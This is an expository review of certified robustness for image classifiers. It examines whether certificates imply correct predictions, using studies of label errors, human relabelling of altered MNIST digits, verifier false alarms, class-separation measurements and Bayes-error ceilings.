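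For example, suppose the input is a single number x, and for all x above 0 class A scores 3x + 1 and class B scores x + 2. The scores are equal at x = 0.5. At x = 10, the prediction therefore stays A within any radius below 9.5, and at x = 100 within any radius below 99.5, even if all the training data lay between −1 and 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in the piece and that the whole certified region fits inside it. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that real images can't move arbitrarily far away, because their colour values have a fixed range.

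The experiments with ordinary images are therefore more relevant in practice. They used a convolutional network for MNIST digits with an accuracy of 98.8%, and a radius at which the verifier certified 95% of the digits. At that radius, the verifier also certified 64.6% of the pictures in a clothing dataset, 48.3% of handwritten letters and 39.4% of Japanese characters. Reading the letter O as a zero is arguably not a mistake, but none of the ten digits is a correct label for a picture of a shoe.

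The results were worse for a larger network that covered all 43 classes of traffic signs. At the radius where 95% of the traffic signs received a certificate, 92% to 96% of CIFAR-10 photographs, which show animals and vehicles, also received one. The range covers three versions of the network, two trained on adversarial examples and one on noisy images.

A fourth version was trained with outlier exposure, which adds unrelated images to the training data so that the network learns not to classify them confidently. This made the certificates misleading, because unfamiliar images tended to have larger certified radii. A traffic sign had a larger radius than an unfamiliar CIFAR-10 photograph in only 18.9% of pairs. Yet a simple detector using only the probability of the top class separated the same two sets in 97.9% of pairs.

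Franco and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that the network's scores vary less around unfamiliar images after this training. This explanation is consistent with the Lipschitz formula, in which a lead of 3 with L = 2 gave a Euclidean radius of 1.06. If the scores change so slowly that L = 0.01 holds throughout the region, a lead of only 0.1 gives a radius of about 7.1. A network can therefore have a large certified radius even when it is very unsure which class is right. Franco and colleagues recommend that engineers use certificates together with a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs.

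### What a user can infer

The estimates above also fail if an attacker chooses the inputs. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that an altered image can look natural to people, receive a wrong class and still carry a large certificate. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) found the same for more recent certified classifiers. The certificates in both papers are true of the area around the altered image, and they do not contradict the original image's certificate because the altered image lies outside the original's certified region. Both papers warn against relying on a certificate as a sign that the label is correct.

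*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues for a change in how the field presents its results. Its first theorem states that a certificate may belong to a right or a wrong class, so its existence does not reveal whether someone has manipulated the input. If the input is already misclassified, the certified radius may be a lower bound on the distance back to the right class. A large radius then means that no small change to the input would correct the error.

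Like Balcan and colleagues, they describe a classifier that gives every input the same class, here with a probability of 0.75. If the classifier is smoothed with σ = 0.5, every input has a certified radius of about 0.34.

Cullen and colleagues accept that manipulated inputs may tend to have smaller certified radii, and that users might use the radius to rank inputs by risk. They call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. In their view, the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on.

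The theorem is correct, but the conclusion about users is somewhat too strong when nobody is manipulating the inputs. On unchanged traffic signs, knowing that a prediction was certified raised the chance that it was right from about 93% to about 99%, which is useful even without a theory to explain it. A missing certificate does not show that a prediction is wrong, since 57% of the uncertified predictions in the invented tally are right, but it can still be a good reason to ask a person to check the input.

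Cullen and colleagues' position is much stronger when there is an attacker. The 99% describes images drawn at random, but an attacker can pick from the other 1% or create new inputs like them. Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that certificates improve security even if the protection is incomplete, but they expect people who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other safeguards. This is plausible, though they offer no measurements of how users behave.

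### Errors in the recorded labels

All of these counts treat the recorded label as correct. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) checked that assumption for ten widely used datasets. An algorithm flagged examples whose recorded label looked improbable given a trained model's predictions, and five paid workers judged each flagged example. For the two largest datasets with many errors, the workers judged only a random sample of the flagged examples. They could choose the recorded class, the algorithm's suggestion, both or neither. An example counted as a label error if fewer than three workers chose the recorded class alone, so the errors include images in which a majority saw both classes.

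The table gives the results for four image datasets common in research on robustness. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Test set | Images | Label errors | Share | Majority chose the suggestion | Majority chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 15 | 0.15% | 10 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 54 | 0.54% | 18 | 4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 585 | 5.85% | 318 | 37 |
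| ImageNet | 50,000 | 2,916 | 5.83% | 1,428 | 293 |

For the remaining errors, either a majority of the workers saw both classes or the workers did not agree. QuickDraw, a collection of sketches, had the highest estimated error rate of the ten datasets, at 10.12%. The audit probably missed some errors, since the workers looked only at examples that the algorithm had flagged. Northcutt and colleagues also found that a few of the corrections were wrong, even when all five workers agreed.

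A wrong label can distort certified robust accuracy in either direction. Suppose a photograph of a tiger is labeled "cheetah". If the network predicts "cheetah" and the verifier certifies the prediction, the score counts an error as a success. If the network predicts "tiger" with a certificate of the same size, the score counts a correct answer as a failure.

The two effects can partly cancel. In the invented tally, suppose that 6 of the 600 successes match a wrong label and that 4 of the 50 certified errors are actually correct. The number of predictions that are both correct and certified is then 600 − 6 + 4 = 598. Certified robust accuracy falls only from 60% to 59.8%, although 10 predictions were scored against wrong labels.

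Since each wrong label affects the result for only one image, the score can be off by at most the share of wrong labels. That is about half a percentage point for CIFAR-10 and nearly 6 points for ImageNet, if the audit found all the errors. Cohen and colleagues reported 49% certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images, and a typical sample of that size would contain about 29 wrong labels.

The effects may not cancel in practice. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on mislabelled images, networks with more parameters matched the wrong labels more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels less often. They attribute this to systematic label errors, which larger networks reproduce more faithfully. Correcting the labels did not change the overall ranking of networks on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. However, on ImageNet the small ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share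 of mislabelled test images rose by 6%. These results concern ordinary accuracy, and a similar audit of certified predictions would also have to count how many of the predictions that match wrong labels are stable.

Label errors matter even more for the counts of certified mistakes, because those counts are so small. The audit's ten datasets did not include GTSRB, but if its labels were as reliable as those of CIFAR-10, about 26 of the 4,800 traffic-sign images would have a wrong label. The convolutional network had about 50 certified errors at the radius of 0.003, so a sizeable share of them could be correct predictions scored against wrong labels. Inspecting those images would show how many are.

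Correcting every recorded label would fix the score only at the test inputs. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) calculates the highest certified robust accuracy that any classifier could reach if its predictions for neighbouring inputs also had to be correct. Published scores, which reuse each test input's label for its neighbours, can exceed this limit.

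## Experiments in which people relabel images inside certified regions

Even if every test point is labeled correctly, the true class could change somewhere inside a certified region. Researchers can check for this by altering an image without leaving the region and asking people what it now shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) did this with handwritten MNIST digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They looked for images that people would put in a new class while a robust network kept its old prediction. Such images must exist wherever a network's correct prediction stays constant beyond the label radius.

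The truth is defined by a labelling oracle, which gives the true class of any input or indicates that the input has none. A panel of 40 people stood in for the oracle. An image so damaged that it no longer looked like any digit did not count as a success.

### Turning one digit into another

An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The main experiments allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.3 or 0.4 (an ℓ∞ limit). At 0.4, a black pixel can become dark grey and a white one can fade to 0.6. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white will usually receive the same image before and after the change. A person can still see the new grey strokes. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier workshop version of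 the same work, shows a 1 and an altered copy that looks like a 4. The two become identical after rounding.

Tramèr and colleagues produced most of the altered digits automatically. For each test image, their program searched for the closest match among training images of other classes, trying slight rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. It then brought the value of each pixel in the test image as close to that match as the limit allowed. The program did not use any network, so the researchers could test every network on the same images. One of them also edited 50 randomly chosen digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit, and tried to make each look like a different digit.

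Each person on the panel classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The labels were unanimous for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% of people agreed on the other two, so careless answers can't explain much of how people labeled the altered ones. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new one.

| Largest change per pixel | Altered by | Label changed |
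|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | hand | 88% |

Another version of the program limited the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change. It changed the label for 55% of the images, and the images whose labels changed differed from the originals in about 26 pixels on average.

The two results at 0.4 show that the percentage found depends heavily on search effort. The program's 37% would have been a serious underestimate of the share of regions that contain another digit. Each percentage is at best a lower limit on that share, because a failed attempt does not prove that a region contains only one class.

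Some of the percentages may rest on a weaker rule than 70% agreement. In the workshop version, Jacobsen and colleagues report that people agreed on a new label for 14 of the 100 automated images at 0.3, agreed on the old label for 74, and reached no agreement on the other 12. Yet the table in the same paper gives a success rate of 21%. The table probably counts an image as changed if the most common answer was a new label. Tramèr and colleagues use that rule when they compare networks with people. The 37% may have the same origin, although for the hand-made images at 0.4 they state that at least 70% of the people chose the new label.

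The panel was also small for the number of images. Forty people each judged about 50 altered digits, which gives about 2,000 judgements for at least 350 altered images, or fewer than six per image on average. One person's answer could often decide whether an image passed the 70% rule.

### A certified network on the same digits

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a certified network on the digits altered by up to 0.4. The network came from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), who used bound propagation during training to make it easier to certify, as described in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. Their best result at a radius of 0.4 was a verified error of 12.06%, or a certified robust accuracy of about 88%, which Tramèr and colleagues state as at least 87%.

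The network gave the original label on 96% of the 100 automatically generated images, but its labels matched people's on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 hand-made images, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, about the rate for random guessing among ten digits.

These figures closely match the success rates. People kept the original label for 63 of the 100 automated images and 6 of the 50 hand-made ones, and the network agreed with them on the same numbers of images. The network almost always gave the original label, so it was right about as often as that label was.

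The proof remains valid even when people relabel the altered images. For a test image x with recorded label y, Zhang and colleagues verify that the network outputs y for every image within 0.4 of x, whatever that image shows. When people read an altered 3 as a 5, the network still outputs 3, as proved. The network did change its answer on a few images, but this does not contradict the proof, since about 12% of test images have no certificate at this radius.

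In a typical sample of 100 test images, about 12 would have no certificate. Even if all 12 were among the 37 images that people relabelled, the other 25 or so would lie inside certified regions. If the new labels are right, the certificates guarantee that the network's answers for those 25 images are wrong.

The hand-made images support a stronger conclusion about MNIST as a whole. The researcher chose the originals at random, so if they are typical, roughly 88% of MNIST digits have a recognisably different digit within 0.4. A constant prediction must be wrong somewhere in each of those regions. At most about 12% of the digits could then have a certificate at this radius that shows the prediction is correct throughout the region, although the network's published score is about 88%. The 12% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 50 images, but sampling error could not explain the gap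 between 12% and 88%.

The result depends heavily on the radius and the dataset. Zhang and colleagues report a certified robust accuracy of about 93% at 0.3, where hand editing changed the label of only 26% of digits, which means that many more of those certificates could be proofs of correctness. It is also far easier to turn one digit into another with a few grey strokes than to turn a lorry into a frog. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset for which anyone had trained networks with strong robustness at such large distances. Their percentages do not apply to photographs, for which researchers use much smaller radii. Whether those radii are small enough depends on how close the classes are to each other.

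### Why more robust networks did worse

Tramèr and colleagues also compared networks on the automatically generated images whose labels people had changed. At a perturbation limit of 0.4, an undefended network matched the new labels on 51% of these images. A network trained on adversarial examples matched 16%, and a classifier that first rounds pixels to black or white matched 8%. At a limit of 0.3, the figures were 33%, 0% and 0%.

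These comparisons are weak by themselves. They involve only 37 images at 0.4 and 21 at 0.3. In the workshop version, the undefended network, like most of the robust ones, agreed with people on none of the images at 0.3, so the advantage of having no defence may depend on which undefended network is used.

A second experiment is more convincing because it varied only the training. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of the same design on adversarial examples, with perturbation limits from 0 to 0.4. As the limit rose, the networks agreed with people less often about the altered digits. Even those trained with limits below 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended network.

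The training objective is part of the reason. Training for robustness at radius r rewards the network for giving every image within r of x the same label as x. Where r exceeds the label radius, some of those images belong to another class, so training rewards the network for misclassifying them.

Such training leaves ordinary accuracy intact, and every network in the comparison still scored 99% on unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the dataset. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so images like the altered ones hardly occur in the training or test set. A network can therefore rely on features that predict the class in MNIST without defining it. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which predicts the digit 8 fairly well in this dataset. Changes of up to 0.4 per pixel barely affect that number, but having many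 bright pixels does not make an image an 8.

The paper makes the argument precise with an artificial problem, simplified here to two numbers per input. The first number is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true class. The second is 1 or −1, and its sign matches the true class in 99% of the dataset. A classifier that uses only the second number is 99% accurate, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its prediction. But a change slightly larger than 0.5 in the first number reverses the true class. At a radius of 0.99, this classifier therefore has a certified robust accuracy of 99%, although an attacker can make it wrong on every input. A classifier that uses only the first number is always right but has a certified robust accuracy of 0% at the same radius.

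Choosing a smaller radius does not fully solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch next to two altered copies at the same Euclidean distance from it. In one, a pineapple has replaced the bird, and the other has random noise that makes no visible difference. A network that is stable over a region containing both copies must give the pineapple the same label as the goldfinch. Shrinking the radius to exclude the pineapple also excludes the noisy copy, whose label should not change. A distance measure that was always smaller between images of the same class than between images of different classes would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as classifying the images perfectly.

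The researchers also tried to remove the misleading features by randomly rotating and shifting the training digits. The resulting networks agreed with people more often than other robust networks did, but less often than the undefended network.

### Later experiments

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found that the automated method "does not correctly determine the labels" of the images it makes. They give no error rate, but the effect on training suggests that the rate was high. Ten people labelled 500 images made by the method, and each image was given the most common answer as its label. The accuracy of an ordinary digit classifier fell from 99.9% to 7.9% after retraining on 500 images with the method's own labels, but only to 95.0% with the people's labels.

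The rates from 2020 came from people's answers, so this finding does not undermine them. Those rates already implied that the program often failed to produce the intended digit. The finding matters to anyone who hopes to test a network this way without paying a panel.

Rauter and colleagues also repeated the comparison between networks on the hand-made images from 2020. An ordinary network agreed with the human labels on 80.0% of them, and the same network after adversarial training agreed on 57.9%. Training on both kinds of altered image gave 71.0% agreement but lowered robustness to ordinary adversarial examples from 88.9% to 79.0%. These results support the trade-off with a new set of trained networks, but the experiment reused the same digits and tested no certified network.

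*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) is the closest later study on photographs. The researchers trained a very robust but uncertified CIFAR-10 network and attacked it by changing each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled those images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 28% of those misclassified, no longer showed a recognisable example of their original class.

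Some of these images were probably hard from the start, since the network was only 93.7% accurate before any attack. But the three people were on average 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals, so the attack did change what they saw. The 28% is a rough figure because there were only three raters, all from the team that ran the study. Still, it suggests that truth proximity sometimes fails for photographs, even at a commonly used radius.

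People are also easier to mislead with images designed against a robust network than with images designed against an ordinary one. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), people saw altered photographs for a fifth of a second and chose among nine animal categories. When the alterations were designed against a robustly trained network and had a Euclidean size of 30, about 90% of the answers differed from the original category. Small alterations designed against ordinary networks had very little effect on people. The robust network's training covered changes only up to size 3, so no one would expect its prediction to hold at size 30.

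*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) concludes that ImageNet networks can resist changes of up to 4/255 and still disagree markedly with human judgements. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) alters MNIST and CIFAR-10 images until the objects are lost in noise, yet the network keeps its label with nearly full confidence. These images have no true class under Tramèr and colleagues' definition, so a label for them is meaningless, but it is not one of the errors that Tramèr's team was looking for.

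### Reported violations that people would accept

A verifier can also make the opposite mistake and report a violation when the network is right. This happens if the true class changes inside a region and the network's prediction changes with it. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the network and most of the human raters chose the same "wrong" class for 39% of their 727 invalid images. That is about 280 images, or 11% of all the network's recorded failures. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) had reported a similar result for attacked ImageNet photographs. Five people judged each prediction, and people could often find the predicted object in the picture.

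Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often verifiers raise false alarms. They allow the oracle to return a set of labels, because some images reasonably have more than one. For example, a sloppy 0 that also looks like a 6 has the set {0, 6}. When a verifier reports an altered image x' that the network labels differently from the original, the report is a false alarm if the new label is in the oracle's set for x'. Otherwise the violation is genuine.

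Asking people about thousands of images was impractical, so Afzal and colleagues used other neural networks instead. The set for an image contains every class that at least 3 of 9 networks predict for MNIST, or at least 4 of 13 for CIFAR-10, roughly 30% in both cases. If five of the nine digit networks predict 1, three predict 7 and one predicts 4, the set is {1, 7}. If no class reaches the threshold, the researchers lower it.

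Afzal and colleagues ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks, with about 1,000 images per network. They used ℓ∞ radii of 0.03 and 0.05 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. The paper gives false-alarm rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but its tables show that these are the rates for only the first network of each dataset at 0.03 (48 of 695 and 12 of 615). Across all the runs, the rates are 5.7% for MNIST (190 of 3,320) and 3.4% for CIFAR-10 (75 of 2,231). They suggest that the rate is higher for MNIST because more digits resemble several classes, but the difference between the datasets is much smaller when all the runs are counted.

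For the first network of each dataset, they also checked the ensemble's decisions by hand:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations reported by the verifier | 695 | 615 |
| False alarms according to the ensemble | 48 | 12 |
| Of these, genuine violations on inspection | 13 | 4 |
| False alarms that the ensemble missed | 44 | 27 |
| False alarms on inspection | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper states 12.86% for MNIST, which does not follow from these counts. It also states that 88.63% of the violations were genuine, which matches 616 of 695 and leaves 11.4% as false alarms. The ensemble was a poor substitute for people, identifying only 35 of the 79 false alarms on MNIST and 8 of the 35 on CIFAR-10.

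Afzal and colleagues then changed the property the verifier checked, so that the prediction could be any class in the ensemble's set for the original image instead of having to stay the same. On the first MNIST network at 0.03, the number of false alarms found by hand fell from 79 to 22, but the number of images for which the verifier proved the property rose only from 294 to 307. In most of the regions that had produced a false alarm, the verifier found another violation, which was genuine.

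The false alarms therefore matter less for the verdicts than for the individual images. Afzal and colleagues conclude that the usual definition can stop a verifier from declaring a trustworthy network trustworthy, but only 13 of this network's 695 negative verdicts changed. The network had no adversarial training, and its regions contained many genuine errors. A more robust network makes fewer genuine errors, so a larger share of its label changes could be defensible. Bartoldson and colleagues' figure of 11%, for a much stronger CIFAR-10 network at nearly the same radius, is consistent with this, although the two teams judged images by different rules.

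The relaxed property also does not guarantee correctness, because the verifier applies the central image's label set, {1, 7}, to the whole region. A network that answers 7 for a nearby image that is clearly a 1 would still pass. A guarantee would require each prediction to belong to the oracle's set for that particular image.

If an image can have a set of correct labels, a constant prediction can be correct across a region even where the image becomes ambiguous, as long as the predicted class belongs to every set. Suppose that 45% of people read an altered digit as a 4 and 40% still read it as a 1. If only the most common answer counts as correct, the network's "1" is an error, but if any label chosen by at least 30% of people counts, both answers are correct. Some of the certified network's disagreements with people on the automated images may be errors only under the first rule. Fewer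 of its disagreements on the hand-made images can be, since at least 70% of people agreed on the new digit there.

Researchers can reasonably treat most people's reading of a handwritten digit as correct, as long as the grey strokes count as part of the digit and not as damage to the image. The correct label for a medical scan, however, depends on what is in the patient's body, and a panel can agree on a label that a biopsy would contradict.

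## Measurements of how close different classes lie

The MNIST experiments allowed visible changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. Most certificates cover far smaller changes. For colour photographs the limit is usually between 1 and 8 brightness steps out of 255, and many researchers assume that such a small change can't turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. If they are right, every image in the certified region has the same true class, so a correct prediction at the centre is correct throughout the region.

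### The case for small radii

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend certificates for small regions. They agree that a network should change its prediction when a visible change alters what an image means, but small regions largely avoid this problem because people often can't detect the changes inside them. A formal definition of "same meaning" would be better, but they doubt that anyone can write one for images in general. A second network could judge whether two images mean the same thing, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. They therefore treat stability in a small region as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses.

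They also prove that, under certain assumptions, certified robust accuracy at radius r is a lower bound on the network's accuracy when an attacker moves each input by up to r. Accuracy here means agreement with c(x'), the true class of the altered input, so the theorem covers error-region failures.

The theorem assumes separation and truth proximity. Separation means that any two inputs that occur in the data and have different true classes are at least 2r apart. Truth proximity means that the true class is constant within r of every input that occurs in the data. Mangal and colleagues call these assumptions mild. They cite measurements in support of separation, and they describe truth proximity as a basic motivation for robust classifiers that separation makes feasible.

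However, the proof uses only truth proximity, at the step where it replaces c(x') with c(x). Truth proximity implies separation, because if two inputs of different classes were 2r apart or closer, the point halfway between them would have to belong to both classes. The reverse fails when only the inputs 3 and 9 occur on the line, as in the earlier example. They satisfy separation for r = 3, but the label radius at 3 is only 2. Measurements of separation therefore support the assumption that the proof does not need.

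A change too small for people to see may still change an image's true class. Any photograph of a cat can be turned into any photograph of a dog in steps too small to notice. At some step, the true class must change or the picture must stop having one. So unless a band of meaningless pictures always separates the classes, there are inputs within any given radius of a change of class, however small the radius. Defending the assumption that imperceptible changes preserve the true class therefore requires the further claim that such inputs hardly ever occur in practice.

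### Distances between differently labelled images

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, provide the measurements that defenders usually cite. They used four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet, which has nine classes. For each training and test image, they searched the training images for the closest one with a different label, using ℓ∞ distance. The table gives the smallest training distance and the smallest test distance for each dataset, next to the radius that researchers typically use. The last column is half the training distance divided by that radius.

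| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the training distance / radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The regions around two images stay apart only if the radius is less than half the distance between the images. All four datasets meet this condition at the usual radius, but SVHN does so by a fairly small margin.

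Yang and colleagues summarise their results as a separation of 3 to 7 times the usual radius. This range compares the full distance between classes with the radius, and leaves out Restricted ImageNet, where the ratio is 36. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) repeats the figure in a stronger form. It defines r as half the distance between classes and reports that r is normally 3 to 7 times the usual radius, which is about twice what the measurements for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN support. It also describes the result as a minimum distance between real-world objects of different classes, although the measurements cover only the images in the datasets.

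The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude some training images. In SVHN, Yang and colleagues found one image that appeared twice, once labeled 1 and once labeled 5. The closest remaining pair with different labels was two noisy images, one of them clearly mislabeled. They calculated the 0.094 after removing these examples, which they count as three out of 73,257. In Restricted ImageNet, they excluded three images that each appeared twice, once labeled as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy images.

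With the duplicates included, the smallest distance in both datasets would be zero. Excluding them makes sense in a study of whether an accurate and robust classifier can exist, because failing to give one image two labels should not count against a classifier. But the smallest distance depends only on the closest pair, so the choice of what to exclude largely determines the result. Networks in use also receive noisy and ambiguous images, which nobody removes first.

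### Why a finite sample looks separated

The smallest distance between two classes in a sample can only stay the same or shrink as the sample grows. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the class changes from A to B at 5, so the true distance between the classes is zero. In a random sample of 100 inputs, the gap between the highest A and the lowest B is about 0.2 on average. With 10,000 inputs it is about 0.002, but it never reaches zero.

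The four image datasets show the same tendency. In each, comparing training images with one another involves more pairs than comparing test images with training images, and the smallest distance found is lower.

As a dataset grows, the measured gap between classes shrinks far more slowly for images than for points on a line. If images filled only 20 dimensions, halving the typical distance from an image to its nearest neighbour would take about a million (2^20) times as many images. The classes in a dataset of 50,000 photographs will therefore look well separated even if they touch.

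Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not show that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for the whole population of images, unless one assumes that the sample represents everything that can occur. They infer that close pairs are rare enough to be missing from the test sets. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 0.21 of a differently labelled training image. If the test images are a random sample, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of new images do. This limits how often new images fall close to those particular training images, but it does not establish a minimum distance between the classes.

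### What the gap says about the images in between

A certified region consists almost entirely of images that nobody has photographed, and the distances between photographs do not determine the true classes of those images. MNIST allows a direct test because people have judged altered digits at known distances. Every test digit is at least 0.812 from the nearest training digit of another class. A radius of 0.4 is less than half that distance, yet in the earlier experiment, hand edits within that radius changed the label people gave to 88% of the digits.

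Two MNIST digits usually differ by almost the full range in at least one pixel, so the ℓ∞ distance between them is large. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the average distance from a training digit to the nearest digit of another class is 0.990. But a grey stroke can turn one digit into another without changing any pixel that much.

Yang and colleagues prove that robustness and accuracy are compatible by using a classifier that would fail on such images. It measures the distance from an input to the nearest known example of each class and predicts the closest class. If the classes are at least 2r apart, a known example of class A is at distance 0 from A and at least 2r from every other class. Moving the input by less than r keeps it within r of A and more than r from every other class, so the prediction stays A.

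For the MNIST training digits, this argument works at any radius up to 0.368, so the classifier would have a certified robust accuracy of 100% on them at a radius of 0.3. If those digits are as easy to edit as the test digits, about a quarter of the certified regions contain a recognisably different digit, which the classifier misclassifies.

Yang and colleagues also repeated their measurements with random labels, found smaller distances, and concluded that natural classes are better separated than random ones. This is true of the smallest distances, which fell from 0.737 to 0.231 for the MNIST training set and from 0.212 to 0.125 for CIFAR-10. However, both datasets still pass the separation test with random labels, because these distances are more than twice the usual radius, which is 0.1 for MNIST and 0.031 for CIFAR-10.

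When random labels replaced the true ones in CIFAR-10, the average distance from an image to the nearest differently labelled image fell only from 0.479 to 0.476. Because random labels give nearly the same distance, the measurement is weak evidence about where the true class changes. It mostly shows that photographs lie far from one another, whatever they depict.

*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) accepts that the datasets are separated but notes that a new image can be far from every other class and even farther from the known examples of its own class. The classifier in the proof would then mislabel the image, possibly with a large certified radius.

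### Changes that alter what people see in a photograph

Measuring how large a change must be before people see a different class tests the small-radius defence more directly. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite several examples from earlier work. In Co and co-authors (2018), an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 makes a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain print, which is also an ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 reliably mislead human labellers (Sharif and co-authors, 2018), and changes of 32/255 can gradually turn an image of one class into another (Tsipras and co-authors, 2019). Two groups had by then tried to train CIFAR-10 networks to be stable at 32/255, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such networks may already ignore changes that matter.

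In their own ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took a change of 19 in Euclidean distance, and turning a hermit crab into a strawberry took 22.

These figures considerably support the small-radius defence. The change of 16/255 is about 12 times the usual radius for Restricted ImageNet, and 25/255 is about 12 times the radius of 2/255 used in many CIFAR-10 certificates. Mangal and colleagues compare certified networks at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, and the pineapple example required a change more than 100 times as large. A clear photograph of a goldfinch is unlikely to have an image of a pineapple within 0.14 of it.

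The margin is much smaller at 8/255, the other common radius for CIFAR-10. At that radius, most raters in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues chose a new class for some of the attacked images.

Each of these sizes is also only an upper limit on the label radius of the images involved, since a more skilful editor might need a smaller change. The distances between photographs are upper limits too, but looser ones. The closest pair of differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images is 0.212 apart, or about 54/255, but a change of 25/255 is reportedly enough to mislead people. A proof of correctness needs a lower limit, which neither kind of measurement can provide.

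### A ceiling from overlapping classes

Some photographs are ambiguous before anyone alters them. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun give the example of a picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. They argue that such overlap between classes limits the certified robust accuracy any network can achieve.

Their starting point is the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate that any classifier can have. If 80% of the inputs that look exactly like x are cats and 20% are dogs, the best available prediction at x is "cat", and it is wrong 20% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all inputs:

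Bayes error = average over x of (1 − probability of the most likely class at x).

Requiring robustness makes classification harder, because every point within distance r of an input must then have the same label as that input. Zhang and Sun model this by averaging each class's probability over the region around every point, which blurs the classes together. They prove that this averaging can never lower the Bayes error.

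To calculate the ceiling, they find the most likely class at each point after blurring. Within r of a point where this class changes, they count all the probability as lost. Everywhere else, they count only the chance that the most likely class is wrong. The ceiling is 100% minus the total loss. On the line, with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 10, a class change at 5 and r = 0.4, the loss is the 8% of inputs between 4.6 and 5.4. The ceiling is therefore 92%, which the perfect classifier reaches.

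For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, Zhang and Sun obtain a ceiling of 67.49%. The best published result they cite, from 2023, is 62.84%, up from 53.89% in 2017. By these figures, certified training had less than 5 percentage points left to gain.

The estimate requires the probability of every possible image in each class, which is unknown. Zhang and Sun approximate it with kernel density estimation, a method that places a small bump of probability around each known image and adds the bumps together. The estimated overlap between two classes depends on how wide the bumps are. With 3,072 colour values per image and only a few thousand images per class, that width can't be determined from the data with any confidence. The two decimal places in 67.49% therefore suggest far more precision than the method can have.

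The formula also has a flaw that better data would not fix. Suppose no inputs occur between 4.5 and 5.5 on the line, and inputs are spread evenly over the rest. A classifier that switches at 5 is right and constant within 0.4 of every input that occurs, so its certified robust accuracy is 100%. The formula nevertheless gives a ceiling of about 99.4%, because it in effect applies the radius twice. Blurring extends class A up to 4.9 and class B down to 5.1, and the formula then counts as failures the blurred inputs that lie within 0.4 of the other class.

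A related gap in the derivation is that a certificate requires the right prediction at every neighbour, while the proof maximises the average share of neighbours predicted correctly. The same classifier need not be best at both. The 67.49% figure is better read as a rough estimate than a proven limit, and a certified network that scored above it would not contradict any theorem about robustness.

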